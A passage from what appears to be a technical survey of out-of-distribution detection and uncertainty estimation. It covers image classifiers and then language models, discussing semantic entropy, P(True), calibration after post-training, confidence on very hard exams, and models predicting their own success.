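Li and colleagues extend the argument to density models with a one-dimensional example. ID and OOD inputs follow Gaussians with means 0 and 2, respectively, and the density model is also a Gaussian. All three have standard deviation 1, and the model's only free parameter is its mean μ.

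The best model of the ID data has μ = 0. It gives inputs of 3 and −3 the same density, so both look equally suspicious. But if half of all inputs are OOD, Bayes' rule gives

p(OOD | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(2 − 2x)),

which is 98% at 3 and 0.03% at −3. The ideal detector treats an input as more suspicious the further it lies to the right. A density model produces this ranking only as μ goes to minus infinity, where it no longer describes the ID data at all. The AUROC is 0.86 for the perfect model and 0.92 for the absurd one.

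The example proves that a better density model can be a worse detector. It also shows how much information about the OOD inputs the ideal detector requires. If their mean were −2 instead, the absurd model's AUROC would be 0.08, and the perfect model's would still be 0.86. The perfect model is the better choice for someone who doesn't know which side the outliers will appear on. Li and colleagues end by calling for methods that estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution, but calculating that probability with Bayes' rule requires some assumption about the other distribution.

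Li and colleagues found a similar conflict in real features. The Mahalanobis distance corresponds to a Gaussian density model, and as they replaced its fitted covariance matrix step by step with a trivial one, the model described the ImageNet features less accurately but detected ImageNet-OOD better. In another of their examples, the familiar data contain 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 of cat, and dogs and cats are equally common, so each dog breed is 100 times rarer than each cat breed. A model that captures the breeds accurately therefore rates every dog as more anomalous than every cat.

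### Whether unlimited data removes epistemic uncertainty

Li and colleagues argue that the objection applies even to epistemic uncertainty, which concerns gaps in what the model learned and not the choice between labels. They reason that with unlimited ID data, the posterior narrows to a single setting of the weights, so epistemic uncertainty vanishes for every input. Foxes and aeroplanes would still be OOD, so epistemic uncertainty cannot be a measure of being OOD.

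One experiment used fixed features from an ImageNet network to train a Bayesian last layer to classify aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. As the training set grew, the posterior narrowed, and out-of-distribution detection got worse until it was almost as poor as with an ordinary last layer.

A layer with a single weight behaves the same way. Suppose the layer predicts a number by multiplying a feature φ by the weight, the weight has a prior variance of 1, the noise has a variance of 1, and φ is 1 in every training example. After N examples, the variance of the prediction due to the weight is

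φ² / (1 + N).

At φ = 100, far outside the training data, the model's uncertainty is 10,000 before training and 0.01 after a million examples. It falls because the model is built on the assumption that the same straight line continues for ever.

The claim fails for other models. In Izmailov and colleagues' example, some pixels are always black, so more data from the usual source never determines the weights on them. In Young's example, more data never reveals the result of a hidden coin toss.

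A more general counterexample comes from Gaussian processes, which place a prior directly on functions. A formula called the kernel determines how strongly the function's values at two inputs are related. D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, discuss the common RBF kernel,

k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / (2l²)),

where l is a length scale. The relation fades with distance, so training data reduce the variance nearby and leave it close to its prior value a few length scales away.

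Functions drawn from a Gaussian process with an RBF kernel are so smooth that knowing one exactly on an interval would determine it everywhere. Under the rougher kernel exp(−|x − x′|/l), uncertainty remains even with unlimited data on an interval. If the prior variance is 1 and the function is known exactly at every point below zero, the posterior variance at a distance d above zero is 1 − exp(−2d/l). This is 0.18 at a tenth of a length scale, 0.86 at one and 0.998 at three, and more data below zero cannot lower it. Whether unlimited data in one region eliminates epistemic uncertainty elsewhere therefore depends on the prior.

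This doesn't help ordinary Bayesian networks, and D'Angelo and Henning dispute the belief that such networks naturally detect outliers. They give a thought experiment with only two possible functions, which differ at every input. Once the data rule out one of them, no epistemic uncertainty remains at any input, however far it is from the data.

An infinitely wide Bayesian network has the same prior over functions as a Gaussian process whose kernel depends on the type of unit. With ReLU units, uncertainty did not follow where the training data lay, whereas cosine units behaved almost like the RBF kernel. Networks of ordinary width, sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, behaved much like their infinite counterparts. In a test on handwritten digits, an infinitely wide ReLU network was much more uncertain about one familiar digit than about a picture of clothing.

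D'Angelo and Henning share Li and colleagues' distrust of ordinary Bayesian networks but attribute the problem to the prior, which people can change. On data that follow a repeating curve, a kernel for periodic functions had about half the test error of the RBF kernel (0.014 against 0.029), but it also gave low uncertainty far outside the data. Assumptions that let a model generalise well beyond its examples also reduce its uncertainty there.

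Photographs also pose the problem of choosing a distance. Pixel distances are a poor measure of how similar two photographs are in content, so practical methods measure distances between features. In feature space, the dogs in the three-class experiment would have many training cats nearby, so even the credal sets of Löhr and colleagues, which depend on nearby evidence, would stay narrow.

### What can be learned in principle

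The experiments concern methods people already use. Fang, Li and colleagues, in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), asked whether any method could succeed. In their setting, an algorithm receives labelled ID examples and must work for a whole list of possible situations, each with its own ID and OOD distributions. If a share α of the test inputs is OOD, the risk of a classifier is

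R = (1 − α) · R_in + α · R_out,

where R_in is its average loss on ID inputs and R_out its average loss on OOD inputs. OOD detection is learnable if the algorithm's expected risk approaches the lowest that its type of classifier can achieve, at a rate that holds for every situation on the list.

The first obstacle is overlap between ID and OOD inputs. Suppose half of the ID inputs and half of the OOD inputs are identical grey squares. Accepting grey squares contributes α/2 to the risk, and rejecting them contributes (1 − α)/2. The better choice depends on α, and ID examples contain no information about it. Fang and colleagues prove that if the list includes every possible situation, detection is not learnable for any type of classifier that can divide inputs into ID and OOD in more than one way.

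Ruling out overlap is not enough. Detection remains unlearnable under three conditions:

- for every input, some classifier of the chosen type would reject it
- the type has a finite VC dimension, meaning that there is a limit to how many inputs it can divide into accepted and rejected in every possible way
- there is no limit to how many different inputs a classifier of this type can accept

Ordinary neural networks generally meet these conditions if the number of possible inputs is infinite. Fang and colleagues prove that, for fully connected networks and for detectors that apply MSP, temperature-scaled softmax or energy to them, detection without overlap is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite and the network is large enough.

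Digital photographs satisfy that condition. With finitely many possible inputs, an algorithm can accept the images it has already seen and reject all others. It never accepts an outlier, and with enough data it accepts nearly all familiar inputs. But there are about 10^7,398 possible images of CIFAR-10's size, so a guarantee that covers every distribution of them has no practical value.

More useful guarantees require narrowing the set of possible distributions. If only finitely many ID distributions are possible and the inputs are bounded, detection is learnable exactly when, for each possible ID distribution, a single classifier can be nearly optimal both on it and on every OOD distribution that might accompany it. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, prove similar impossibility results for AUROC, which does not depend on α, so not knowing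 how common outliers are is only part of the difficulty.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, relax the definition to include algorithms that eventually succeed in every situation, even if no fixed number of examples is enough for all situations. The table gives their results for detection with no restriction on the type of classifier.

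| Assumption | Eventual success | A fixed number of examples is enough |
|---|---|---|
| ID and OOD inputs never overlap | no | no |
| A gap of known size separates them | yes | if the ID inputs lie in a region of limited size |
| No overlap, and the density of either group changes gradually | yes | if the ID inputs lie in a region of limited size |
| No overlap, and the ID inputs have a density and fill a convex region | yes | no |

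The first row disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. For the second row, the algorithm accepts any input within a distance τ of a training example and rejects the rest. If every outlier lies more than τ from all familiar inputs, the algorithm never accepts an outlier, and it misses fewer familiar inputs as the training examples fill the familiar region. This algorithm closely resembles the KNN detector, which Fang and colleagues note is consistent when such a gap exists.

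These theorems neither confirm nor refute Li and colleagues' argument. Photographs of cats and dogs hardly overlap as images, so the result about overlap does not imply that the dogs are undetectable. The overlap appeared when the network reduced the images to features. A gap between familiar inputs and outliers helps detection only if the network preserves it, and training on cats, aeroplanes and trucks does not require it to preserve the gap between cats and dogs. Fang and colleagues regard a theory of when near-OOD inputs can be detected as an open problem.

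### Predicting errors instead

Guérin and colleagues would replace the question. They define the scope of a network f as the set of inputs it answers correctly,

D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)},

where Ω(x) is the correct answer, and they want a monitor to reject everything outside it. Anyone with labelled test data can check such a monitor without deciding where the training distribution ends.

Results depend considerably on whether the goal is to detect shifted inputs or classification errors. Suppose a network classifies 1,000 familiar pictures with 95% accuracy and 1,000 blurred ones with 80% accuracy. A perfect shift detector rejects all the blurred pictures, which catches 200 of the 250 errors but also discards 800 correct answers.

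Guérin and colleagues compared six monitors on two network designs and 27 collections of OOD images, which included new classes, covariate shifts and images altered to fool the classifier. The monitors' OOD detection scores did not identify which one was best at catching errors. Leaving misclassified training images out of the data used to fit the monitors improved them. The network's features for such an image are usually not typical of its labelled class, so including it trains the monitor to accept a mistake.

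How well a confidence score detects errors depends on the kind of error. Jaeger and colleagues ranked confidence scores by how well they detected several kinds of failure. For CIFAR-10 networks, the largest logit ranked twelfth on ordinary test images and eleventh on corrupted ones, but first or second on three sets of images from new classes. A developer who changes the goal to predicting errors therefore still has to guess which kinds will be common.

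Predicting errors instead of detecting new classes removes one of Li and colleagues' two objections to confidence scores. A network may well misclassify a photograph that has several suitable labels, so low confidence is an appropriate warning. The other objection remains, because a network can still confidently classify a dog as a truck, and a monitor that uses the same features and logits has no more information about that error than an OOD detector has. An error predictor also doesn't indicate that a new class has appeared.

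### Pretraining on many more classes

Broad pretraining addresses the missing features directly. A network that has learned from pictures of thousands of things is more likely to have features that separate dogs from cats, even if its final task involves only cats, aeroplanes and trucks. Li and colleagues accept that this generally helps. Among 54 ImageNet networks, the AUROC of MSP rose almost in line with accuracy until accuracy reached about 75%. Above that, AUROC varied more between networks of similar accuracy, and the pretraining data had a larger effect.

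The largest improvement on ImageNet-OOD came from networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the source of ImageNet-OOD's images. These networks had probably learned from the supposedly new classes. If so, the test no longer measures how a network responds to something it has never encountered, though this doesn't matter to users who only want to reject anything outside their list of classes.

Even with broad pretraining, a detector has to use the right features. In Li and colleagues' largest network, using the outliers to select directions closed much of the gap between the best practical detector and the oracle. Rozumnyi and colleagues' vision-language models likewise did far better when given the correct names for the unfamiliar objects. Users can often supply such names for everyday things, but not for a disease that nobody has described.

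## Estimating what a language model does not know

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it works as a classifier over its whole vocabulary. A softmax gives every possible next token a probability, a program samples one, and the lengthened text becomes the input for the next step. The network learns these probabilities in pretraining, by predicting the next token in an enormous collection of text. It can produce some answer to any written question, and it has no list of trained subject classes that an input could fall outside, so no input corresponds exactly to a fox shown to a network trained to classify cats and dogs.

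The training distribution is also hard to define. Developers often keep their data secret, and the datasets are too large for anyone to say what resembles them. Even if resemblance could be measured, it would be a weak guide to whether an answer is right, because a model may get a fact wrong that appeared once in its training data and correctly add two numbers whose sum never appeared there. Most researchers therefore try to estimate whether the answer itself is right. This is error prediction, which Guérin and colleagues recommended as the goal for image classifiers.

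People call a fluent but false answer a hallucination, but the term covers several kinds of failure. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, focus on confabulations, which are wrong, arbitrary answers that change with the random sampling of tokens. For example, when asked for the target of the drug sotorasib, a model may name one variant of a protein on one run and a different variant on the next. A model that learned a common misconception instead gives the same wrong answer every time. Several of the methods below can detect confabulations but not these consistent errors.

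### Token probabilities

The most direct estimate is the probability of the answer itself. For a question x and an answer s made of tokens s₁, s₂ and so on, it is

P(s | x) = Π_i P(s_i | s₁, …, s_{i−1}, x).

The probability a model assigns to a whole answer falls as the answer gets longer, whether or not it is right. If every token has a probability of 0.9, an answer of five tokens gets 0.59 and one of 20 tokens gets 0.12. Averaging the log probabilities over the tokens removes this difference, though Farquhar and colleagues concede that doing so has little theoretical justification. Mao, Venkat and colleagues (2026) point out in *Confidence over Time* that easily predicted filler words can dominate the average in long chains of reasoning. They instead compute an average for each step of the reasoning and look for patterns in how these averages rise and fall. The patterns typical of wrong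 reasoning were much the same across four benchmarks, while those of correct reasoning varied more, so a method that detects wrong reasoning may carry over to new tasks better than one that detects correct reasoning.

A language model can also seem uncertain because it splits probability among different wordings of the same answer. If it gives "Paris" a probability of 0.40, "It's Paris" 0.35 and "The capital of France is Paris" 0.25, no single wording looks likely, although the model never names another city. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) describes this as mixing uncertainty about meaning with uncertainty about phrasing.

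Multiple-choice questions avoid both problems, because the answer is a single letter. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested models with 0.8 to 52 billion weights and found that the largest assigned well-calibrated probabilities to the letters when the question listed the options. But when they replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both got much worse. Unlike the cat-dog network, the largest model could answer "neither", but it chose that option too rarely, and showing it 20 worked examples did not help.

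### Asking about the answer

Kadavath and colleagues extended the multiple-choice format to open questions. They had the model answer a question, then gave it the question and its proposed answer and asked whether the answer was true or false. The probability the model assigns to "true" is called P(True).

Without worked examples, P(True) stayed near 50% for most answers and was poorly calibrated. With 20 examples in the prompt, it was reasonably calibrated, and answers that scored above 50% were right much more often than the rest. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them also helped, though less for code and mathematics than for short answers. Judging its own answers is harder for a model than judging options that people wrote, probably because it only produces answers it already rates as plausible. Models of every size were better at telling right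 answers from wrong ones when the answers came from smaller models.

P(True) requires access to token probabilities, which companies do not always provide. Stated confidence needs only text, because the user asks the model for a percentage along with its answer. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin, 2026) reports that earlier work found these percentages are often a better guide than token probabilities for models further trained on human preferences.

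A single confidence percentage for a long response does not show which parts to distrust. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (Abbasli, Wang and Toyoda, 2026) splits each response into short claims and scores each claim by combining how often it appears in resampled responses with, for models whose probabilities are not accessible, the model's stated confidence. With GPT-4o, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.006 on trivia questions but 0.412 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions. The error was higher on TruthfulQA because GPT-4o stated misconceptions with confidence, which raised the scores of false claims.

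Cross-examination, which probes an answer for contradictions through further questions, reduced GPT-4o's error on TruthfulQA to 0.112. With a small Mistral model, however, its error was 0.997, about as bad as possible. Abbasli and colleagues also found that better calibration did not always mean better ranking. On the trivia questions, the method with the ECE of 0.006 had an AUROC of 0.623, whereas GPT-4o's uncorrected answer probabilities had a worse ECE (0.090) but a better AUROC (0.765).

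### Predicting success from the question

A user may want to know whether a model can answer a question before it tries. Kadavath and colleagues trained models to predict this probability, which they called P(IK), for "I know". They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and counted the correct ones. If 20 were correct, the training data included the question 20 times with the label "know" and ten times with the label "don't know", so the best prediction was two thirds. They added an extra output to the network for this prediction and retrained the whole network along with it.

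The table shows how well P(IK) separated questions that the largest model usually got right from those it usually got wrong. The left column gives results after training on trivia alone, and the right column gives results after training on trivia and the next three tasks in the table, but not the school mathematics.

| Questions | AUROC, trained on trivia | AUROC, trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|
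| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Last word of a passage | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| School mathematics problems | 0.624 | 0.752 |

Distribution shift therefore also affects the confidence estimate. It is easy to check whether a question resembles those used to train the estimate, although nobody can tell whether it is familiar to the language model itself. On the last-word task, the model trained on trivia gave low scores to nearly everything. Only the mathematics problems were unlike the training questions in both columns, so 0.752 is the best indication of what broader training achieves on a new task.

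P(IK) might measure only how hard a question is for models in general. Kadavath and colleagues tested this with two models of similar ability but different pretraining data. Each model predicted its own success somewhat better than the other's, but the effect was small. Stronger evidence against this possibility is that P(IK) rose when the prompt included a document containing the answer, and it responded sensibly to good and bad hints for mathematics problems.

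A probe applies the same idea with less computation. It is a small classifier trained on the language model's activations, the numbers its layers compute as it processes or generates text. The language model itself stays unchanged. Farquhar and colleagues trained a probe on the final layer's activations to predict whether an answer would be right. It worked well on questions like those in its training set, but clearly worse on questions from a different dataset. This is a serious weakness because warnings are most useful on new kinds of questions.

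### Semantic entropy

Farquhar and colleagues' method measures how much the meaning of a model's answers varies when the model answers the same question repeatedly. It needs no labelled answers.

1. Sample several answers to the same question, ten in their main experiments.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question. Another language model makes this judgement.
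3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group C to get P(C | x), and rescale the totals so that they sum to one.
4. Compute the entropy over the groups, −Σ_C P(C | x) log P(C | x).

If token probabilities are unavailable, the share of the ten answers in each group can replace P(C | x). Farquhar and colleagues found that this simpler version worked about as well.

Suppose the question is "What is the capital of Australia?" and all ten answers differ in wording. Six mean Canberra, three Sydney and one Melbourne. The shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the semantic entropy is

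−(0.6 log 0.6 + 0.3 log 0.3 + 0.1 log 0.1) = 0.90 nats.

The table compares this with other possible sets of ten answers. The middle column counts every wording as a separate answer.

| Ten answers, grouped by meaning | Entropy over wordings | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 Canberra | 2.30 | 0 |
| 6 Canberra, 3 Sydney, 1 Melbourne | 2.30 | 0.90 |
| 10 different cities | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| 10 Sydney | 2.30 | 0 |

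Entropy over wordings is useless here because it is the same in every row. Semantic entropy ranks the first three rows correctly, but it gives the best possible score to the fourth, in which the model makes the same mistake ten times.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on five sets of questions, about trivia, general knowledge, biology and simple mathematics, with models of 7 to 70 billion weights. They withheld the accompanying texts so that the models would make more mistakes. The average AUROC for predicting wrong answers was 0.790 for semantic entropy, 0.691 for entropy without grouping, 0.698 for P(True) and 0.687 for the probe. Semantic entropy did about equally well with small and large models. P(True) seemed to improve with size, so the gap may be smaller for today's far more capable models.

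In a test on longer texts, GPT-4 wrote biographies of 21 little-known people, from which 150 factual claims were extracted. A language model wrote questions to which each claim would be the answer, and GPT-4 answered every question three more times. A claim was suspect if the new answers disagreed with it or with each other. This method beat both P(True) and asking whether the claim was true, although P(True) was slightly ahead once the system had rejected the most suspect fifth of the claims.

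The grouping step can cause errors. When some answers gave the launch of a television service as "1998" and others as "1 October 1998", the method put them in separate groups and reported a confabulation. Questions with many right answers are also a problem. If the question were "Name a city in Australia", the third row of the table would contain ten correct answers and still have the highest possible entropy. Farquhar and colleagues state that they do not separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty.

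Sampling ten answers and comparing their meanings takes a lot of computation. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) reduces it with a Bayesian treatment of the unknown distribution over meanings. *SEReDeEP* (2025) describes another shortcut, which is to train a linear probe to predict semantic entropy from the activations of a single pass through the model. Training the probe does not require labels for which answers are correct, but the probe also learns to give low scores to mistakes the model repeats.

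### Errors that every sample repeats

Semantic entropy misses the error in the ten "Sydney" answers because it depends only on the model's own distribution of answers, not because its formula is faulty. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) stresses this dependence and includes a test of the resulting blindness. Two models with identical distributions get identical scores, even if one model's answers are correct and the other's are not. Drawing more samples from the same model cannot change this.

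How much this matters depends on how common repeated errors are. Farquhar and colleagues argue that confabulations must make up a large share of mistakes, because a probe that could in principle learn to spot other kinds too did worse than their method. This is weak evidence, since the probe may have been a poor one. The models they tested also date from 2023, and the share of repeated errors could be different in models that rarely contradict themselves.

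Comparing different models can expose some of these errors. If one model answers "Sydney" ten times and another answers "Canberra" ten times, each has a semantic entropy of zero, but the 20 answers together have 0.69 nats. All of that is mutual information, which earlier sections used as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. This comparison misses the error if the models share the misconception, which is quite likely when their training data contains much the same web text.

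### What became of ensembles

Sampling answers repeatedly resembles using an ensemble, but all the samples come from one setting of the weights. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) argues that small changes to a model can greatly alter the probabilities of its answers, so the semantic entropy computed from them is itself uncertain. A deep ensemble would reveal this uncertainty, but training five large language models to get one confidence score is impractical for almost everyone.

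Manchingal and colleagues instead use LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that adjust a pretrained model while its own weights stay fixed. They train several adapters on the same task with different settings and resampled data. They then keep the lowest and highest probability that any adapter gives to each answer, so that the predictions form a credal set. Most earlier work averages the adapters' predictions, which hides whether they agree. Manchingal and colleagues' system commits to an answer only if that answer's lowest probability exceeds the highest probability of every alternative.

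Suppose three adapters give "Paris" probabilities of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, and "Lyon" 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. The lowest value for Paris is above the highest for Lyon, so the system answers "Paris". If the third adapter instead gave Paris 0.2 and Lyon 0.7, the two ranges would overlap and the system would return both names. With three models of 7 to 9 billion weights, the system gave a single answer to 73–91% of multiple-choice questions, and 89–98% of those answers were right. Corrupting the accompanying text reduced the share of questions that received a single answer from 87–92% to 65–71%.

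Manchingal and colleagues present the rule as free of thresholds, but the number of adapters acts rather like one. They prove that adding an adapter can only widen the intervals, so the rule commits less often with a larger set. The adapters also share all their pretrained weights, so a misconception from pretraining will probably appear in all of them. In that case, this kind of ensemble is no better than a single model at detecting it.

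Park, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation for Large Language Models via Knowledge Distillation*, start from a technique for speeding up language models. A small draft model proposes the next few tokens, and the large target model checks them all in one pass. Park and colleagues use several drafts and treat them as a stand-in for the posterior of the large model. If q₁ to q_K are the drafts' predictions for the next token, q_mix is their average and p_T is the target's prediction, averaged over plausible weights, their score is

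(1/K) Σ_k KL(q_k ‖ p_T) = JSD(q₁, …, q_K) + KL(q_mix ‖ p_T).

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how much the drafts disagree, and has the same formula as the mutual information of an ensemble. The last term measures how far their average is from the target. Suppose only two tokens are possible, and two drafts give the first token probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, while the target gives it 0.9. The disagreement is 0.10, the distance from the target is 0.15, and the score, which is their sum before rounding, is 0.26.

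Because of the last term, the score can indicate high uncertainty in the large model when only the small models are uncertain. Suppose both drafts give each of two tokens 50% because the question is too hard for them, and the target correctly gives one token 99%. The disagreement between the drafts is zero, but the score is 1.61. Park and colleagues assume that the drafts represent the target's posterior, and this assumption fails where the large model is better than the small ones.

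The experiments used draft models with 3 billion weights and a target model with 8 billion, tested on school mathematics problems. Training the drafts on separate parts of the data kept them from becoming too alike. The method reduced the error in estimated epistemic uncertainty by up to 37% compared with other ways of training drafts, and detected hallucinations about as well as a much slower method. However, the "true" uncertainty came from three copies of the target with random noise added to their weights. This noise is a convenient substitute for the real posterior, and nobody knows how closely it resembles that posterior.

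### Calibration before and after post-training

Early results suggested that calibration would improve as models grew. Kadavath and colleagues found this in almost all their tests. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports that when GPT-4 answered medical exam questions with an average probability of 0.96, it was right 93% of the time. Its predecessor, GPT-3.5, was right 55% of the time at the same average probability.

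These early studies also found that post-training could undo the benefit. Post-training is the further training that teaches a base model to follow instructions and give answers people prefer. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 showed that the base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and the post-trained model much less so. Kadavath and colleagues had seen the same loss of calibration in their own models a year earlier, but they largely corrected it on three tests by dividing the logits by a temperature of 2.5. Post-training had apparently preserved the ranking of the answers and mainly exaggerated the differences between their logits.

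Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, offer an explanation that also covers open-ended questions. They sample 50 answers to a question, group them by meaning and take the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. Suppose a model is 70% confident on a set of questions but right on only 60% of them. If we count only whether the text contains the favoured answer, the average logarithmic loss is 0.696, and lowering the confidence to 60% would reduce it to 0.673. Pretraining minimises this loss, so it should already have made such an easy improvement. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no improvement of this kind remains.

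To make the correction, the network must adjust its first token according to how likely it is to reach each answer. The argument therefore applies only where the network can predict its own distribution of answers before it starts writing. This is plausible for questions about capital cities but not for a problem that takes a page of working. Nakkiran and colleagues drew three predictions from this argument and tested them in more than 650 experiments on models with 0.5 to 72 billion weights.

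- Base models that answer directly should be calibrated. Nearly all were, including those with under a billion weights.
- Post-training that rewards preferred answers can break calibration, because it minimises a different loss. Many post-trained models were overconfident. In one family, a version trained only to imitate good answers stayed fairly well calibrated, and one trained on human preferences did not.
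- Step-by-step reasoning can break it too. On mathematics, base models that reasoned first were underconfident. Their most frequent answer was almost always right, but it often had only a modest share of the 50 samples.

The explanation holds only for questions like those in the pretraining data. Nakkiran and colleagues assume that each of their question sets resembles a reasonably large part of those data. Better calibration on a new kind of question would not have reduced the pretraining loss, so there is no reason to expect pretraining to have produced it. Out-of-distribution inputs therefore remain a problem for language models in theory, although nobody can say in practice exactly which inputs are out of distribution.

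### Whether capability brings calibration

Among base models answering directly, Nakkiran and colleagues found no correlation between accuracy and calibration error. Kadavath and colleagues saw calibration improve with model size, but they measured the probabilities of answer letters, while Nakkiran and colleagues measured how often each meaning appeared in a model's answers. Small models may also have trouble with the multiple-choice format itself, which could explain some of the improvement with size.

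Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, asked more generally which safety tests merely track how capable a model is. They compared dozens of language models on MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice questions. The correlation between accuracy and calibration depended almost entirely on the measure:

| Measure of calibration | Chat models | Base models |
|---|---|---|
| Root-mean-square calibration error | 20.1% | 2.5% |
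| Brier score | 95.5% | 98.6% |

The root-mean-square error is a variant of the ECE that takes the square root of the average squared gap across bins. The Brier score also rewards telling right answers from wrong ones, and across models this part follows accuracy closely. A larger model's better Brier score may therefore reflect only its higher accuracy. Image classifiers on ImageNet showed the same contrast, with correlations of 15.2% for the root-mean-square error and 98.5% for the Brier score. Chat models had a calibration error 11.5% higher on average than base models, consistent with the other results on post-training.

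The comparison covers models up to early 2024 and uses token probabilities. It does not show whether later training improved the confidence that models state in words, which is what most users see.

### Confidence on very hard questions

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan et al., 2025), a test of expert knowledge in many fields, has become the usual benchmark for measuring the confidence that language models state. Phan and colleagues prompt each model for an answer and a confidence from 0% to 100%, then compute the root-mean-square calibration error. Every model they tested was poorly calibrated, often giving wrong answers with high confidence. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reports that most models still had calibration errors above 70% as of September 2025.

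Calibration error is hard to interpret without the model's accuracy. A model that answers 10% of questions correctly and always states 80% confidence has a calibration error of 70 percentage points. If it always stated 100% confidence, the error would be about 90 points, the most that overconfidence alone can produce at that accuracy. *HLE-Verified* (2026), which corrected faulty questions in Humanity's Last Exam, reports results for Gemini 3 Pro that can be compared with this limit.

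| Questions | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error if always certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole exam, original | 40.4% | 56 | 60 |
| Whole exam, corrected | 48.2% | 49 | 52 |
| Revised questions, before revision | 19.0% | 74 | 81 |
| Revised questions, after revision | 48.9% | 45 | 51 |

In every row, the model did only slightly better than if it had reported 100% confidence in every answer. Correcting the questions lowered the calibration error almost entirely by raising accuracy. Some of the apparent overconfidence had come from errors in the exam, because a correct answer given with justified high confidence looks overconfident when the answer key is wrong.

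The same arithmetic affects comparisons over time. A model with 75% accuracy would have a calibration error of about 25 points even if it were always certain, so part of any fall in error since 2025 comes simply from better answers. Showing that models have become better at recognising their mistakes would require checking whether their confidence is lower on wrong answers. A very hard exam is also an unfavourable sample, because a model that is right 90% of the time when it reports 90% confidence on ordinary questions can look badly overconfident on questions chosen to make it fail.

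*Why Language Models Hallucinate* adds that calibration error does not measure hallucination, because a model that always answers wrongly with 0% stated confidence has a calibration error of zero. The measure has still spread to other fields, including theoretical computer science, where *TCSAlgBench* (2026) applies it to 398 problems. Each model states its confidence in a proof before a verifier checks it.

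*GRACE* (2025), an older comparison of language models with people, reveals the clues to a question one at a time. The best human teams were more accurate and better calibrated than the models of early 2025.

### Models predicting their own success

When a model carries out a task over many steps as an agent, it matters whether it can predict that it will fail. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested this on programming tasks with Llama, GPT and Claude models.

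Each model estimated its chance of solving each of 1,140 short Python problems, then attempted them. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most distinguished easier problems from harder ones better than chance. Newer and more capable models were generally no better at this. The Claude models were an exception. Their overconfidence fell and their AUROC tended to rise with capability, though most of them started below several Llama and GPT models.

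In a second experiment, each model received nine offers of work in a row, earning $1 for each task it accepted and solved and losing $1 for each it accepted and failed. It could solve only half the tasks, so accepting every offer would have earned nothing on average, while accepting only the tasks it could solve would have earned an average of 50 cents per offer. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned from its failures and began accepting only about half the offers, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 kept accepting offers at nearly the same rate and earned about nothing.

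The models' choices were mostly consistent with their stated chances of success, so the poor decisions came from the estimates. For example, a model that estimates an 80% chance of success should accept, because its expected gain is 60 cents, but if its real chance is 50%, its expected gain is zero. The Sonnet models improved mostly through greater caution, since their ability to tell which tasks they could solve hardly changed. In this respect, the improvement resembles temperature scaling.

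In the last experiment, ten models worked on longer software repairs and re-estimated their chance of success after every action, up to 70 times. Barkan and colleagues expected the estimates to improve as the models learned more about each task. But all the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, because their confidence also rose on tasks they would eventually fail. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the test, became substantially less overconfident. Models trained to reason at length did no better than the others.

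The newest models in the study, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are now about a year old, and Barkan and colleagues warn that calibration could improve quickly. They also turned off hidden reasoning in the first two experiments, because a model could otherwise have solved the problem before estimating its chance of success. The estimates in those experiments may therefore be worse than the ones the models would give after reasoning.

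## Why language models answer when they do not know

A confidence estimate prevents a false answer only if something acts on it. A separate program can block answers with, for instance, high semantic entropy or low stated confidence, or the model itself can reply "I don't know". Models often answer even when the questions they should decline can be identified from their activations.

### A signal without a decision

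Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, measured both the signal and the decision just before a model writes its first token. They divided the vocabulary into tokens that begin an abstention, such as "Unsure", and all other tokens. The commit-abstain margin is the highest logit among the other tokens minus the highest logit among the abstention tokens. A positive margin means the model leans towards answering. For example, an answerable question might have a margin of 6 and an unanswerable one a margin of 2. The margin is correctly lower for the unanswerable question, but the model answers both because both margins are positive.

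They tested ten models with 3 to 14 billion weights on questions with no known answer, questions about passages that lack the answer, and multi-step questions with a supporting document removed. The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.811, and its sign matched what the model then wrote in 97.6% of cases. But the margin was positive for an average of 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for a Qwen model to 41% for a Gemma model.

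Nguyen and colleagues call this a failure of control rather than of knowledge. The AUROC only partly supports that. An AUROC of 0.811 means that an unanswerable question gets a higher margin than an answerable one in about one pair in five, so no cut-off would get every decision right. For one small Llama model on the reading test, the AUROC was 0.640, so the margin was a weak guide to whether a question was answerable.

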